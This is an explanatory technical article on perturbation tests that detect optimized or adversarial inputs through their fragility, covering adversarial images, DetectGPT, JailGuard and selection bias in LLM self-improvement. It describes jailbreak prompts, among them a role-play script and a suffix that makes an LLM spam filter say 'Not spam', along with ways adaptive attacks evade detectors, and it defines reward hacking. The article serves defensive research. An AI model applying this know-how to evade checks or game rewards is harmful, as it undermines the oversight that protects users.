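# Fragility under small changes as a sign of optimization

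## What a perturbation test is and what it tries to tell apart

A perturbation test tries to detect images, prompts or answers that a search procedure has tuned to get a particular result from a machine-learning system. The test makes small random changes to an item and measures how much the system's result changes. It relies on the observation that tuned items often stop working after such changes, while ordinary items usually give about the same result.

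The simplest example comes from image recognition. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, presented a photo of a tabby cat with small pixel changes that made Inception v3, an image-recognition network from Google, label it a desktop computer. Enlarging the altered picture by 0.2% brought back the label "tabby cat". Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, altered the test pictures of two standard collections until the networks got none of them right. Faint random noise or light compression then restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and 70% on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories). The networks scored 93.56% and 76.13% on the unaltered pictures, and a little noise leaves most of those correct labels unchanged.

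The altered cat is an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. It belongs to a wider class of *optimized artifacts*, which are inputs or outputs that a search picked because they raised some score. The search can be as simple as generating a thousand candidates and keeping the best. A *natural input* is one that nobody selected for its effect on the score in question. If someone picks a holiday photo from fifty because of the light, it is still a natural input for the cat detector.

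### Scores that an optimizer can raise

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. It computes a number for each label, called the class score or *logit*, and outputs the label with the highest logit. The important quantity is often the difference between two logits, which *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) calls the log-odds. If "cat" has a logit of 9 and "desktop computer" has a logit of 4, an attacker has to close a gap of 5 to change the label from "cat" to "desktop computer".

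For an image, the *gradient* is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which a chosen score changes as that value increases. An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute this list and nudge every pixel value in the direction that moves the score the way they want. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares a "fast" method, which makes the whole permitted change in one step, with iterative methods that move each pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, recompute the gradient and step again. The iterative methods find finer alterations, which matters a good deal for detection.

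A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. This number is tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A passage of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, has a *log-probability* of about −23, or −2.3 per token. Text the model predicts better scores closer to zero. Language models are initially trained on this same quantity, as *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

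Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the *reward signal*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes rewards computed by a fixed program, such as a set of software tests, from rewards given by a second model trained on human preferences. The program's output is often just 0 or 1 (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), and even a reliable checker usually measures only a narrow kind of quality. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and training can favor answers that it scores too highly. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

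### The test in general form

Call the item *x* and the score *s*. The test also needs a perturbation family *q*, which is a rule for producing random, slightly changed copies of *x*: add noise of a given strength, swap a few characters, paraphrase a sentence. Draw *k* copies *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ from *q* and compute

*T*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − [*s*(*x*₁) + … + *s*(*x*ₖ)] / *k*

A large *T*(*x*) means that the score drops when the item changes. The test flags *x* if *T*(*x*) reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

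A cruder version measures the share of copies whose label differs from the original's. It uses the same formula, but the score *s* is 1 for a copy that keeps the original label and 0 for one that loses it. The original scores 1, so if 8 of 20 copies flip, *T* is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Logits carry more information than flips, because noise can push the log-odds back toward the true class without changing the label. Roth and colleagues base their test on that shift in log-odds.

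*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the general formula almost unchanged to recognizing machine-written text. The score is the passage's log-probability under the suspected model. To make each copy, the method blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and another language model, T5, fills the gaps. DetectGPT then divides *T* by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, so a given drop counts for more when those scores are close together. Prompts are harder to test because a chatbot returns text, not a single number. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore sends several altered copies of a prompt to the model and measures how far the responses differ in meaning.

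Fragility therefore depends on the score and the family of changes as well as the item, so an item that is fragile under one family can be robust under another. Kurakin and colleagues used 1,000 images to measure the "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that a given change returns to the correct label. Adjusting brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the images made by the fast method and the basic iterative method, so a test that varied only brightness would have found very little fragility. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80–90% of the images made by iterative methods.

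Natural photos show the same dependence. The *margin* of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the model's decision changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary between labels is nearly flat, a step in a random direction has to be roughly √*d* times the margin before the label changes, where *d* is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, so the factor is about 390. A photo can therefore be very stable under random noise even though a tiny change in the worst direction would change its label. If the worst direction is chosen from within a random 1% of the dimensions, the step needs to be only about ten times the margin. Perturbation tests draw their changes at random because a search for the worst nearby change would find nearly everything fragile, including natural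 photos.

The choice of score matters just as much. If an image was tuned to raise one network's "desktop computer" logit, there is no particular reason to expect small changes to the image to have a large effect on its file size.

### Optimized, optimized against this model, or harmful

A high *T* is evidence that an input was optimized, but not that it is harmful. The altered cat, for example, is thoroughly optimized but harmless. Harmful inputs also don't have to be optimized, as with a bluntly worded request for bomb-making instructions.

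The data that Zhang and colleagues collected mix these properties. Some of their attack prompts contain strings that an automated search found. Others are role-play scripts that people wrote by hand, such as one in which Machiavelli invents a chatbot with no morals. A few contain nothing objectionable. In one of these, text added after a lottery scam leads a spam filter built on a language model to answer "Not spam". The evaluation counts all of these as attacks, so the overall accuracy of 86.14% reported on text measures how well the test separates attacks from ordinary prompts, not how well it separates searched strings from unsearched ones.

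The result of a perturbation test may also depend on which model the artifact was optimized against. Mitchell and colleagues test whether one particular language model produced a passage, so a negative result doesn't rule out another model. With images, the effects of optimizing against one model can carry over to another, which Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) list as transferability in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. Kurakin and colleagues printed images that they had tuned against Inception v3 and held them in front of a phone app that ran a different network, and the app mislabelled them too. Because the images weren't optimized against the app's network, one would have to measure whether they are also fragile when that network does the scoring.

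### Detecting an item and repairing it

Random copies can also be used for repair, which the literature does not always distinguish from detection. A system can classify several noisy copies of an image and return the most common label, instead of flagging the image as suspicious. The recovery to 85% that Dziedzic and Krishnan report is a measure of repair, since it is based on how often the disturbed picture gets the right label. SmoothLLM, a chatbot defence that Zhang and colleagues use as a comparison, also performs repair by combining the responses to several altered copies of a prompt into one final response.

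Repair requires noise strong enough to swamp the attack but weak enough to leave ordinary pictures recognizable. Detection places fewer demands on the noise. Roth and colleagues use noise as "a probing instrument and not as a direct means of recovery", and they choose replacement labels for suspicious images with a separate rule. Against one standard attack on CIFAR-10, they detected 99% of the altered images and gave 92% of them the right label.

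So detection looks like the easier job. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose that a detector handles every change to a photo up to size *ε*, in the sense that it either flags the changed photo or labels it correctly. Then somebody can build a classifier that labels the photo correctly under every change up to *ε*/2:

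1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it raises no flag, use its label.
2. If it does raise a flag, search all images within *ε*/2 of the incoming one for any that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original photo lies within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that range. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

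The search in step 2 is far too slow for anyone to deploy such a classifier, but the construction is useful for checking other people's results. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them, if their reported results were correct, would imply classifiers far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build. That is a good reason to doubt those results. However, the theorem concerns the worst change an attacker could make, and it puts no such limit on a detector that only has to catch attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

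### Error rates and AUROC

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of optimized items that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of natural items that it flags (false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives, in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*). Lowering the threshold raises both, so Roth and colleagues set the highest false positive rate they will accept, say 1%, and then catch as many attacks as that limit allows.

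A single accuracy figure can hide how often a test wrongly flags benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that their test classifies over 80% of benign prompts correctly, so it could wrongly flag nearly one in five. That many false alarms would be hard to tolerate in a product where almost all prompts are benign.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a test's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the test ranks a random optimized item above a random natural one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three optimized items have *T* values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two natural ones have 0.4 and 0.1. The optimized item has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Mitchell and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles written by the language model GPT-NeoX, compared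 with 0.81 for the best earlier method of the same type. The AUROC covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so a test with a high AUROC can still miss many optimized items when the false positive rate has to stay very low.

### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis is that all optimized items are fragile and natural ones are not. Some detection researchers come close to claiming this. Zhang and colleagues build on the principle that "attacks are inherently less robust than benign ones", regardless of attack method. Mitchell and colleagues suppose that *T* is large with high probability for a model's own text and tends toward zero for all human writing.

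The strong form is false as a universal claim. After showing the fragile cat, Athalye made a more robust one by tuning the image for many randomly rescaled views at once, instead of the single view used in the usual attack. The result stayed adversarial at every scale he had aimed for. When he added random rotations, shifts and noise to the search, the resulting image survived those too. Later the same year, labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) presented a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labels a rifle from every viewpoint.

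The claim about natural items fails too. In one experiment, Kurakin and colleagues selected photos that the network classified correctly, along with adversarial versions, made with the fast method, that it misclassified with high confidence. They printed both sets and photographed the prints. The network then misclassified about 18% of the natural photos and correctly classified only 5.1% of the adversarial ones.

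The weak form claims only that items from a known optimizer are more fragile *on average* than natural items, under a stated score and a stated family of changes, when the person running the optimizer is unaware of the test. That last condition matters a lot because an *adaptive attacker* knows about the test and makes passing it one of the goals of the search. One compression-based defence that Dziedzic and Krishnan examined kept accuracy as high as 50% against attackers who did not know about it, but accuracy was 0% against those who did.

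Knowing the optimizer also matters. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the printing experiment with their most aggressive iterative method, at the same maximum change per pixel, 87.5% of the adversarial images returned to the correct label, compared with 5.1% for the fast method. A threshold set on images from the iterative method could miss most of the images from the fast method.

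## Why optimization often leaves fragile results, and when it does not

In the printing experiment, most of the iterative method's images returned to the correct label but few of the fast method's did, so optimization alone doesn't make an image fragile. Fragility also depends on where the search stopped, how much of the selected result's score was luck, and how sharply the score falls around that result. Any one of these can make a result fragile on its own.

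### Stopping just past the boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It might output "desktop computer" if the total is above zero and "cat" if it is below. The total changes fastest in the direction that the weights define, and not at all in directions at right angles to it. The boundary between the labels is therefore flat, and only movement along the direction of the weights can change the label.

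An attacker who wants to alter the cat image as little as possible moves it along the decisive direction and stops as soon as the total crosses zero, just inside the "desktop computer" region. Any search for the smallest change that flips a label ends near the boundary for the same reason. If the result were well inside the new region, a slightly smaller change would also have worked.

If the image lies a distance *a* past the boundary, random noise carries it back with probability Φ(−*a*/σ). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the decisive direction, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

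| Distance past the boundary | Noisy copies that return to "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 46% |
| 1σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.13% |

A test that counts label changes would easily catch an attacker who stops at 0.1σ and almost never catch one who continues to 3σ. Dziedzic and Krishnan undid attacks with faint noise, but they had tuned those attacks to stay as close as possible to the original picture. They found that the noise stops working if the attacker goes further, and that the larger changes can still be invisible to a person.

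The same noise has little effect on natural photos because most of it lies outside the decisive direction. A random arrow of length 1 in *d* dimensions has *d* components whose squares add up to 1. No component is special, so each square averages 1/*d* and a typical component is about 1/√*d* in size. A random step of length *t* therefore moves the image only about *t*/√*d* along the decisive direction, which explains the factor of √*d* between the margin and a random step.

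Fawzi and colleagues give explicit constants for this factor. In their general version, the step is in the worst direction within a random set of *m* dimensions, which reduces the factor to √(*d*/*m*). The prediction is tight when *m* is at least 250. For a single random direction it is only a rough guide, because some directions lie almost at right angles to the decisive one. Half of all random directions need a step of more than about 1.5√*d* margins. They also checked the formula on four image networks, with 1,000 images each. With *m* at one hundredth of *d*, the necessary step was on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted.

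A tester can tell a natural photo from an attacked one by adding random noise and checking how often the label changes. Suppose a photo with 150,528 pixel values lies a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value. The whole noise pattern has a length of about 39, far more than the change an attacker needs, but it typically moves the photo by only 0.1 along the direction that leads straight to the boundary. The natural photo is ten standard deviations from the boundary, so its label practically never changes. If an attacker has moved the photo by 1.01, it sits 0.01 past the boundary, or 0.1 standard deviations, and 46% of its noisy copies return to the original label.

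A flat boundary can't fully explain this recovery, however. If the boundary is flat and the noise is symmetric, at most half of the noisy copies of an altered picture can land back on the correct side, yet Dziedzic and Krishnan recovered about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Something must make the wrong label rarer around the altered picture than a flat boundary allows.

### Picking a winner by an imperfect score

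A search can leave fragile results even when there is no boundary. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, such as a quirk of the grader that happens to favor that candidate. Quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. Quality and error contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for about 2.3 of the winner's score. The winner's true quality is therefore better than that of roughly 99% of the candidates, but the score overstates it by about 2.3.

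*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for this overestimate as √(*V*(1 − λ)) · *m*_N, where *V* is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and *m*_N is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. With *V* = 1, λ = ½ and *m*_N = 3.24, the formula gives 2.3 again. Statisticians call this effect the *optimizer's curse* or the *winner's curse*. If all candidates are equally good (λ = 0), the winner is the candidate with the largest error. The paper illustrates this with an auction in which ten bidders estimate the value of the same item. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

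The result of a perturbation test here depends on how the perturbation changes the two parts of the score, quality and error. If it redraws the error and leaves the quality alone, the copies of the winner score 2.3 on average, and the drop *T* is also about 2.3. If it leaves 80% of the error in place, *T* is only about 0.46. If it leaves all of the error, *T* is zero, however much luck went into the winner's score. For example, if a grader overrates long answers, a paraphrase of the same length keeps the undeserved points, so a test based on such paraphrases would not detect the error. A perturbation that damages quality can instead produce false positives, because natural items lose points too.

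Even the ideal perturbation doesn't separate the two groups cleanly. Unselected candidates have an average error of zero, but any one of them may well have an error of 1 or 2, and redrawing that error lowers its score too. With enough copies to average out the test's randomness, the AUROC in this example is about 0.97, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test catches only about half of the winners.

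Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. To get a fresh measurement error, Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 questions not used for selection. Its score during selection had been 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

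For changes that the system accepted in the first round, using 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and Hu and Tang's version of the formula predicted 9.0. The agreement is good only on average; on one task, the formula predicted 7.0 points and the overstatement was 12.9. The test works because it changes the questions rather than the instruction. Scoring the winner again on the same 16 questions would mostly reproduce the same luck. Selection by a reward model raises the same problem, since the model's quirks also persist from one scoring to the next.

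### Curvature at the top of a hill

If a search has continued until no small change raises the score, then small random changes lower the score on average, just as every small step from the top of a hill leads down.

To find out by how much, Dziedzic and Krishnan's analysis offers a starting point: the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a given point. For a small noise vector η,

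*s*(*x* + η) ≈ *s*(*x*) + ηᵀ∇*s*(*x*) + ½ ηᵀ*H*η

The term with the gradient, ∇*s*(*x*), gives the change that the slope alone would produce. *H* is the *Hessian*, a square table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope for pixel value *i* changes as pixel value *j* increases. A diagonal entry, where *i* = *j*, describes how the score curves when only that pixel value changes. It is negative where the score curves downward, as on a hilltop, and positive where it curves upward, as in a valley.

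Now average over noise whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The gradient term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to go uphill as downhill. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian drop out too, because the product of two independent entries of the noise averages to zero. On the diagonal each squared entry averages σ², which leaves

average change in score ≈ ½σ² · tr(*H*)

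The *trace*, tr(*H*), is the sum of the diagonal entries. At a smooth local maximum none of these entries is positive, so the trace is negative unless the score is flat in every direction. For example, the score *s* = 10 − 3*u*² − *v*² peaks at *u* = *v* = 0. Its diagonal entries are −6 and −2, so the trace is −8. With σ = 0.1, the score drops by ½ × 0.01 × 8 = 0.04 on average. With the sign reversed, the formula gives the average value of *T*, so a perturbation test on a smooth score measures curvature. DetectGPT applies this idea to text.

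In high dimensions, the curvature along each coordinate can be tiny and still add up to a large effect. If the Hessian's diagonal entry for each of 150,528 pixel values is only −0.001, the trace is about −150, and noise with σ = 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.75.

The same adding-up, here of slight curvature over many directions, can explain the 85% recovery. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If an altered picture lies 0.1σ past the boundary, and the boundary curves gently around the wrong label, equally in all directions, then its radius of curvature has to be about 1,350σ for 85% of the noisy copies to return to the correct label. A circle that large would look like a straight line in any plot of the picture's surroundings. The slices of real decision boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues plotted look nearly flat, but those boundaries could still curve enough to matter for random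 noise. For a single random direction, their theorem requires the boundary's curvature to be at most a small fraction of 1/*d*, measured in units of the margin.

A natural input usually isn't at a peak of the score. The score can curve upward in some directions and downward in others, and these curvatures may largely cancel, but it also has a slope there, which makes the test noisy. If the gradient has a length of 5 and σ is 0.1, the copies' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A tester would need about 156 copies to reduce the uncertainty in their average to 0.04, the size of the drop in the example above.

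Not every optimized input is at a peak either. Many attacks on images limit how much each pixel can change, and the search often ends at that limit while the score is still rising. The trace can have either sign there. Dziedzic and Krishnan did find elevated gradients and curvature around adversarial images, but those images were close to the originals.

### When the search itself is noisy

Suppose the search scores only randomly disturbed copies of each candidate. It then maximizes the average score, approximately *s*(*x*) + ½σ² · tr(*H*), so sharp peaks lose more height than flat ones. For example, one peak has height 10 and trace −400, and another has height 9 and trace −100. Without noise, the search favors the first. With σ = 0.1, the averages are 8 and 8.5, so it favors the second, which is lower and flatter. A perturbation test with the same noise would measure an average drop of 0.5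 there, compared with 2 on the sharp peak. Athalye deliberately used this kind of search when he tuned his cat image for many random rescalings at once.

Evolution can produce robust results without anyone intending it, because offspring are copies of their parents with mutations. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) uses a simple model in which a strain's growth rate is its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that remain viable. At mutation rate μ, that share is e^(−αμ), where a larger α means more vulnerability to mutations. Strain A has a copying speed of 1.1 and α = 0.4, while strain B has a copying speed of 1 and α = 0.2. Strain A wins as long as μ is below 0.48. At μ = 1, strain A grows at a rate of 0.74 and strain B at 0.82, so strain B takes over despite copying itself more slowly. Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*.

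Wilke and Adami also describe an experiment with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. Each of 40 strains evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one, producing a pair of organisms. The researchers picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in copying speed and had the members of each pair compete. In every pair, the organism evolved at the low rate copied itself at least 50% faster, and in two pairs more than ten times faster. These faster copiers won all 12 contests at low mutation rates and lost all 12 at high ones.

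Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the contests in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* and confirmed the result under the original conditions. When they randomized a starting condition that the original study had held fixed, the average mutation rate at which the flatter organism began to win rose from about 1.4 to about 2.0 mutations per genome, and one of the 12 pairs no longer showed a clear pattern. The direction of the effect seems solid, but the crossover point depends partly on chance. Many RNA viruses have rates around or below 1 mutation per genome, so Comas and colleagues doubted that the numbers apply to them.

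*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar result for a different kind of replicator. As the networks evolved under a high mutation rate, lethal mutations became rarer, and neutral or slightly harmful ones became more common.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that survival of the flattest, despite its name, is a case of survival of the fittest, because robustness to mutations is part of fitness when mutations are frequent. Similarly, an artificial search run under noise optimizes just as much as one run without it, but the score it optimizes includes robustness to that noise.

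### Robust to the expected, fragile to the rest

Robustness to one kind of disturbance may come with fragility to another. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied this with a toy model of a forest, a 32 by 32 grid in which each site is empty or has a tree. A spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of sites that still have trees afterwards. Sparks are common in some parts of the forest and rare in others, and the designer knows where.

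In a random forest, the yield collapses once the trees are dense enough to form one huge connected cluster. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the best expected yield. This produced compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, and yields above 0.9. The blocks were smaller where sparks were more common.

Such a forest copes very well with the sparks it was designed for. But a single tree planted in a firebreak can let a fire leak into the next block. And if the sparks fall evenly over the grid, they start hitting the big, poorly divided blocks, so large fires become more likely than small ones. In a random forest, moving a few trees or moving the sparks doesn't change the distribution of fires. Designers can protect an optimized forest against misplaced trees or several sparks at once, but they have to give up some yield.

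Carlson and Doyle drew from this a diagnostic that is close to a perturbation test. If small rearrangements or changed conditions radically alter a system's behavior, "then, chances are, the system is HOT", meaning that design or evolution has tuned it. They also warned that it is hard to predict which details such a system will be sensitive to. If a tester's perturbations happen to resemble the disturbances used in the original search, the system will appear very stable.

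The diagnostic also depends on the comparison group. The toy model compares a designed forest with a random one, which is insensitive to small changes by construction. Natural photos and human-written sentences aren't random grids, so the model doesn't guarantee that they are equally insensitive.

### Bugs or features

If different search methods find different kinds of solutions, then the method used to find adversarial images should determine whether they are fragile. The clearest evidence that it does comes from a long debate about what adversarial images are.

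*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that adversarial images exploit real patterns in the data. The paper defines a *feature* as any number computed from an image, and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change to the image, and non-robust if a small change can reverse it. A cat's ears would be a robust feature, while a faint texture that people don't notice might be a non-robust one. A network trained only for accuracy will use both kinds.

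Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take the CIFAR-10 training pictures and choose a wrong target class for each, such as "bird" for a picture of a cat.
2. Alter each picture slightly until a trained network assigns it to the target class, and relabel it accordingly. To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled.
3. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

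If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should score no better than the 10% expected from guessing. It scored 63.3% when the targets were random. It still scored 43.7% when each class always had the same wrong target, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The tiny alterations therefore carried information that a network can use to recognize real birds and cats.

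*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) modified the usual iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image to push the attacked network toward a target class. Nakkiran's version also pushes a group of similar, separately trained networks toward the *correct* class, so that it finds alterations that fool only the attacked network. It succeeded about as often as PGD (98.6% against 99.6%). But when Nakkiran gave the images to a freshly trained network, only 0.8% of his alterations produced the target class, compared with 52.1% for PGD. A new network trained on his images scored only 2.5% on ordinary pictures, against 23.7% for one trained on PGD images in the same setup. He concluded that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs "depends on how you find them".

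He also showed that fragility can arise with no subtle features in the data. His toy task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. A network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed almost all of its answers after a change of 0.01.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results but replied that they had never claimed that *all* adversarial examples come from features, a point they had made in a footnote to their paper. The two sides therefore hardly disagree on the narrow question. Both accept that some adversarial examples come from features and others don't, and that a standard gradient search mostly finds the first kind. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended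 the original findings.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured fragility directly. It compared adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures made with ordinary PGD to others made with Nakkiran's method, after applying random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes to both sets. The PGD pictures kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. The Nakkiran pictures kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label. A perturbation test using these changes would miss nearly all of the PGD pictures and catch nearly all of the Nakkiran ones. The PGD pictures held up partly because the network had seen the same kinds of random changes in training and had learned to ignore them.

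Crawford and colleagues also plotted the attacker's objective around some of the pictures. It curved sharply around the bugs, but around the feature-based pictures it curved about as much as it does around natural images. This fits the curvature explanation, although a few plots along random directions are weaker evidence than the label counts.

Ordinary attacks also produce bugs when they can change a picture only slightly. Crawford and colleagues counted the successful PGD pictures that barely affected four separately trained copies of the network, moving the copies' outputs less than a tenth as far as they move between natural pictures of the two classes. These made up 64.3% of the successful pictures when the attack could move each pixel value by 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. The share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. An attack with a tight limit is also likely to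 end close to the boundary, which gives its pictures a second reason to be fragile. The share also depends on how the attacked network was trained. A training method that favors flat regions in the network's own weights cut the share at the tightest limit from 64.3% to 27.8%.

### What each explanation needs

A search can leave a fragile result by stopping at a boundary. This happens only if the outcome switches at some point, as a label or a pass/fail grade does, and nothing makes the search continue past that point. The search may be keeping the change small, or it may halt at the first success. An attack that makes the network as confident as it can within the allowed change does continue past the boundary, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

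Selection on error applies to text and computer code as readily as to images, because it needs neither a boundary nor a smooth score. It needs a score whose errors differ between candidates, enough candidates for luck to affect which one is selected, and a perturbation that replaces those errors with new ones while leaving quality mostly intact. The last condition is the hardest to check, because checking it requires some idea of what the errors are.

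The curvature explanation applies only when the score is smooth and the search reached a peak without exposure to similar noise along the way. The noise also has to be small compared with the width of the peak, or the Taylor approximation fails. If a grader returns only 0 or 1, the score's slope is zero almost everywhere, so the formula can't measure fragility.

The three explanations also predict different responses to stronger perturbations. If an attacker has pushed an item just past a flat boundary, the share of flipped labels climbs quickly once the noise exceeds that small overshoot, then levels off near one half. A drop due to curvature quadruples when σ doubles, as long as the noise stays small. A drop due to selection grows until the perturbation has completely redrawn the error. After that, further changes only damage quality. A tester can therefore get some idea of why an item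 is fragile by repeating the test at several strengths, but not from a single measurement.

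## Noise tests for adversarial images

The fragility of an adversarial image depends partly on where the attack stops, which differs between the two standard attacks on image classifiers. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, while projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the worst error within a fixed maximum change. A noise test can therefore work very well against one attack and poorly against the other.

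### The smallest change and the worst error

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), minimizes a sum of two terms:

*D*² + *c* · max(*M*, −κ)

*D* is the size of the change to the image. *M* is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the attacker's target label, so it is negative once the attack has worked. With κ = 0, the second term can't fall any further once *M* is negative. A lead of 0.01 for the target label then scores the same as a lead of 5, and only a smaller change to the image can lower the total. The resulting image therefore lies just past the boundary. A larger κ requires a bigger lead and moves the image further past the boundary. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), researchers often use this attack as a harder benchmark for defences.

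PGD is the basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues used, but with a random starting point within the permitted change. The limit might be changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. After the label flips, PGD keeps changing the image within that limit to make the network more and more confident in the wrong label.

### Feature squeezing

An early test, from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), compares a network's label probabilities for an image with those for a simplified copy. The paper simplifies images by storing colors with fewer bits, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, or averaging similar patches. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 2 if the network assigns all the probability to one label for the original and to a different label for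 the copy.

The test uses three squeezed copies of an image and keeps the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of natural images exceeded it, which requires no adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14. A score that high means that more than half of the probability has moved to other labels, so a few natural images are very fragile too.

Across all the attacks they tried, the test caught 84.5% of the successful adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, but the rate varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10 it caught every image from the standard Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 55% of those from the basic iterative method and 21% of those from the one-step fast method. A year later, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger settings of existing attacks easily got past the test, with changes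 that were still hard to see.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared nine kinds of change on ImageNet photos in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) and found a similar pattern. The table gives the share of images that three of the resulting tests flagged.

| Change to the image | Carlini-Wagner | Fast method | Basic iterative method | Natural photos |
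|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 45% | 44% | 29% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Colors reduced to 4 bits | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |

With colors reduced to 4 bits, the pattern reverses for the iterative method, and the test flags natural photos more than three times as often as adversarial images. These adversarial images are unusually stable, and a test for fragility alone can't detect that.

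Liu and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the scores from all nine changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single change. But they trained and tested it on the same three attacks, so the result doesn't show how it would do on an unfamiliar attack.

### Which label gains from the noise

Feature squeezing measures how much the network's output changes. The test by Roth and colleagues also takes into account which label benefits. If the network calls a picture a desktop computer and noise consistently makes "cat" more likely, the picture may be an altered cat. The test works as follows:

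1. Let *y* be the label that the network gives the image. For every other label *z*, compute the log-odds, the logit of *z* minus the logit of *y*. This is negative, because *y* has the highest logit.
2. Add random noise to the image many times and compute the average change in the log-odds.
3. Subtract the average change for natural training images of class *y*, and divide by the standard deviation of that change. This gives a standardized score for the pair (*y*, *z*).
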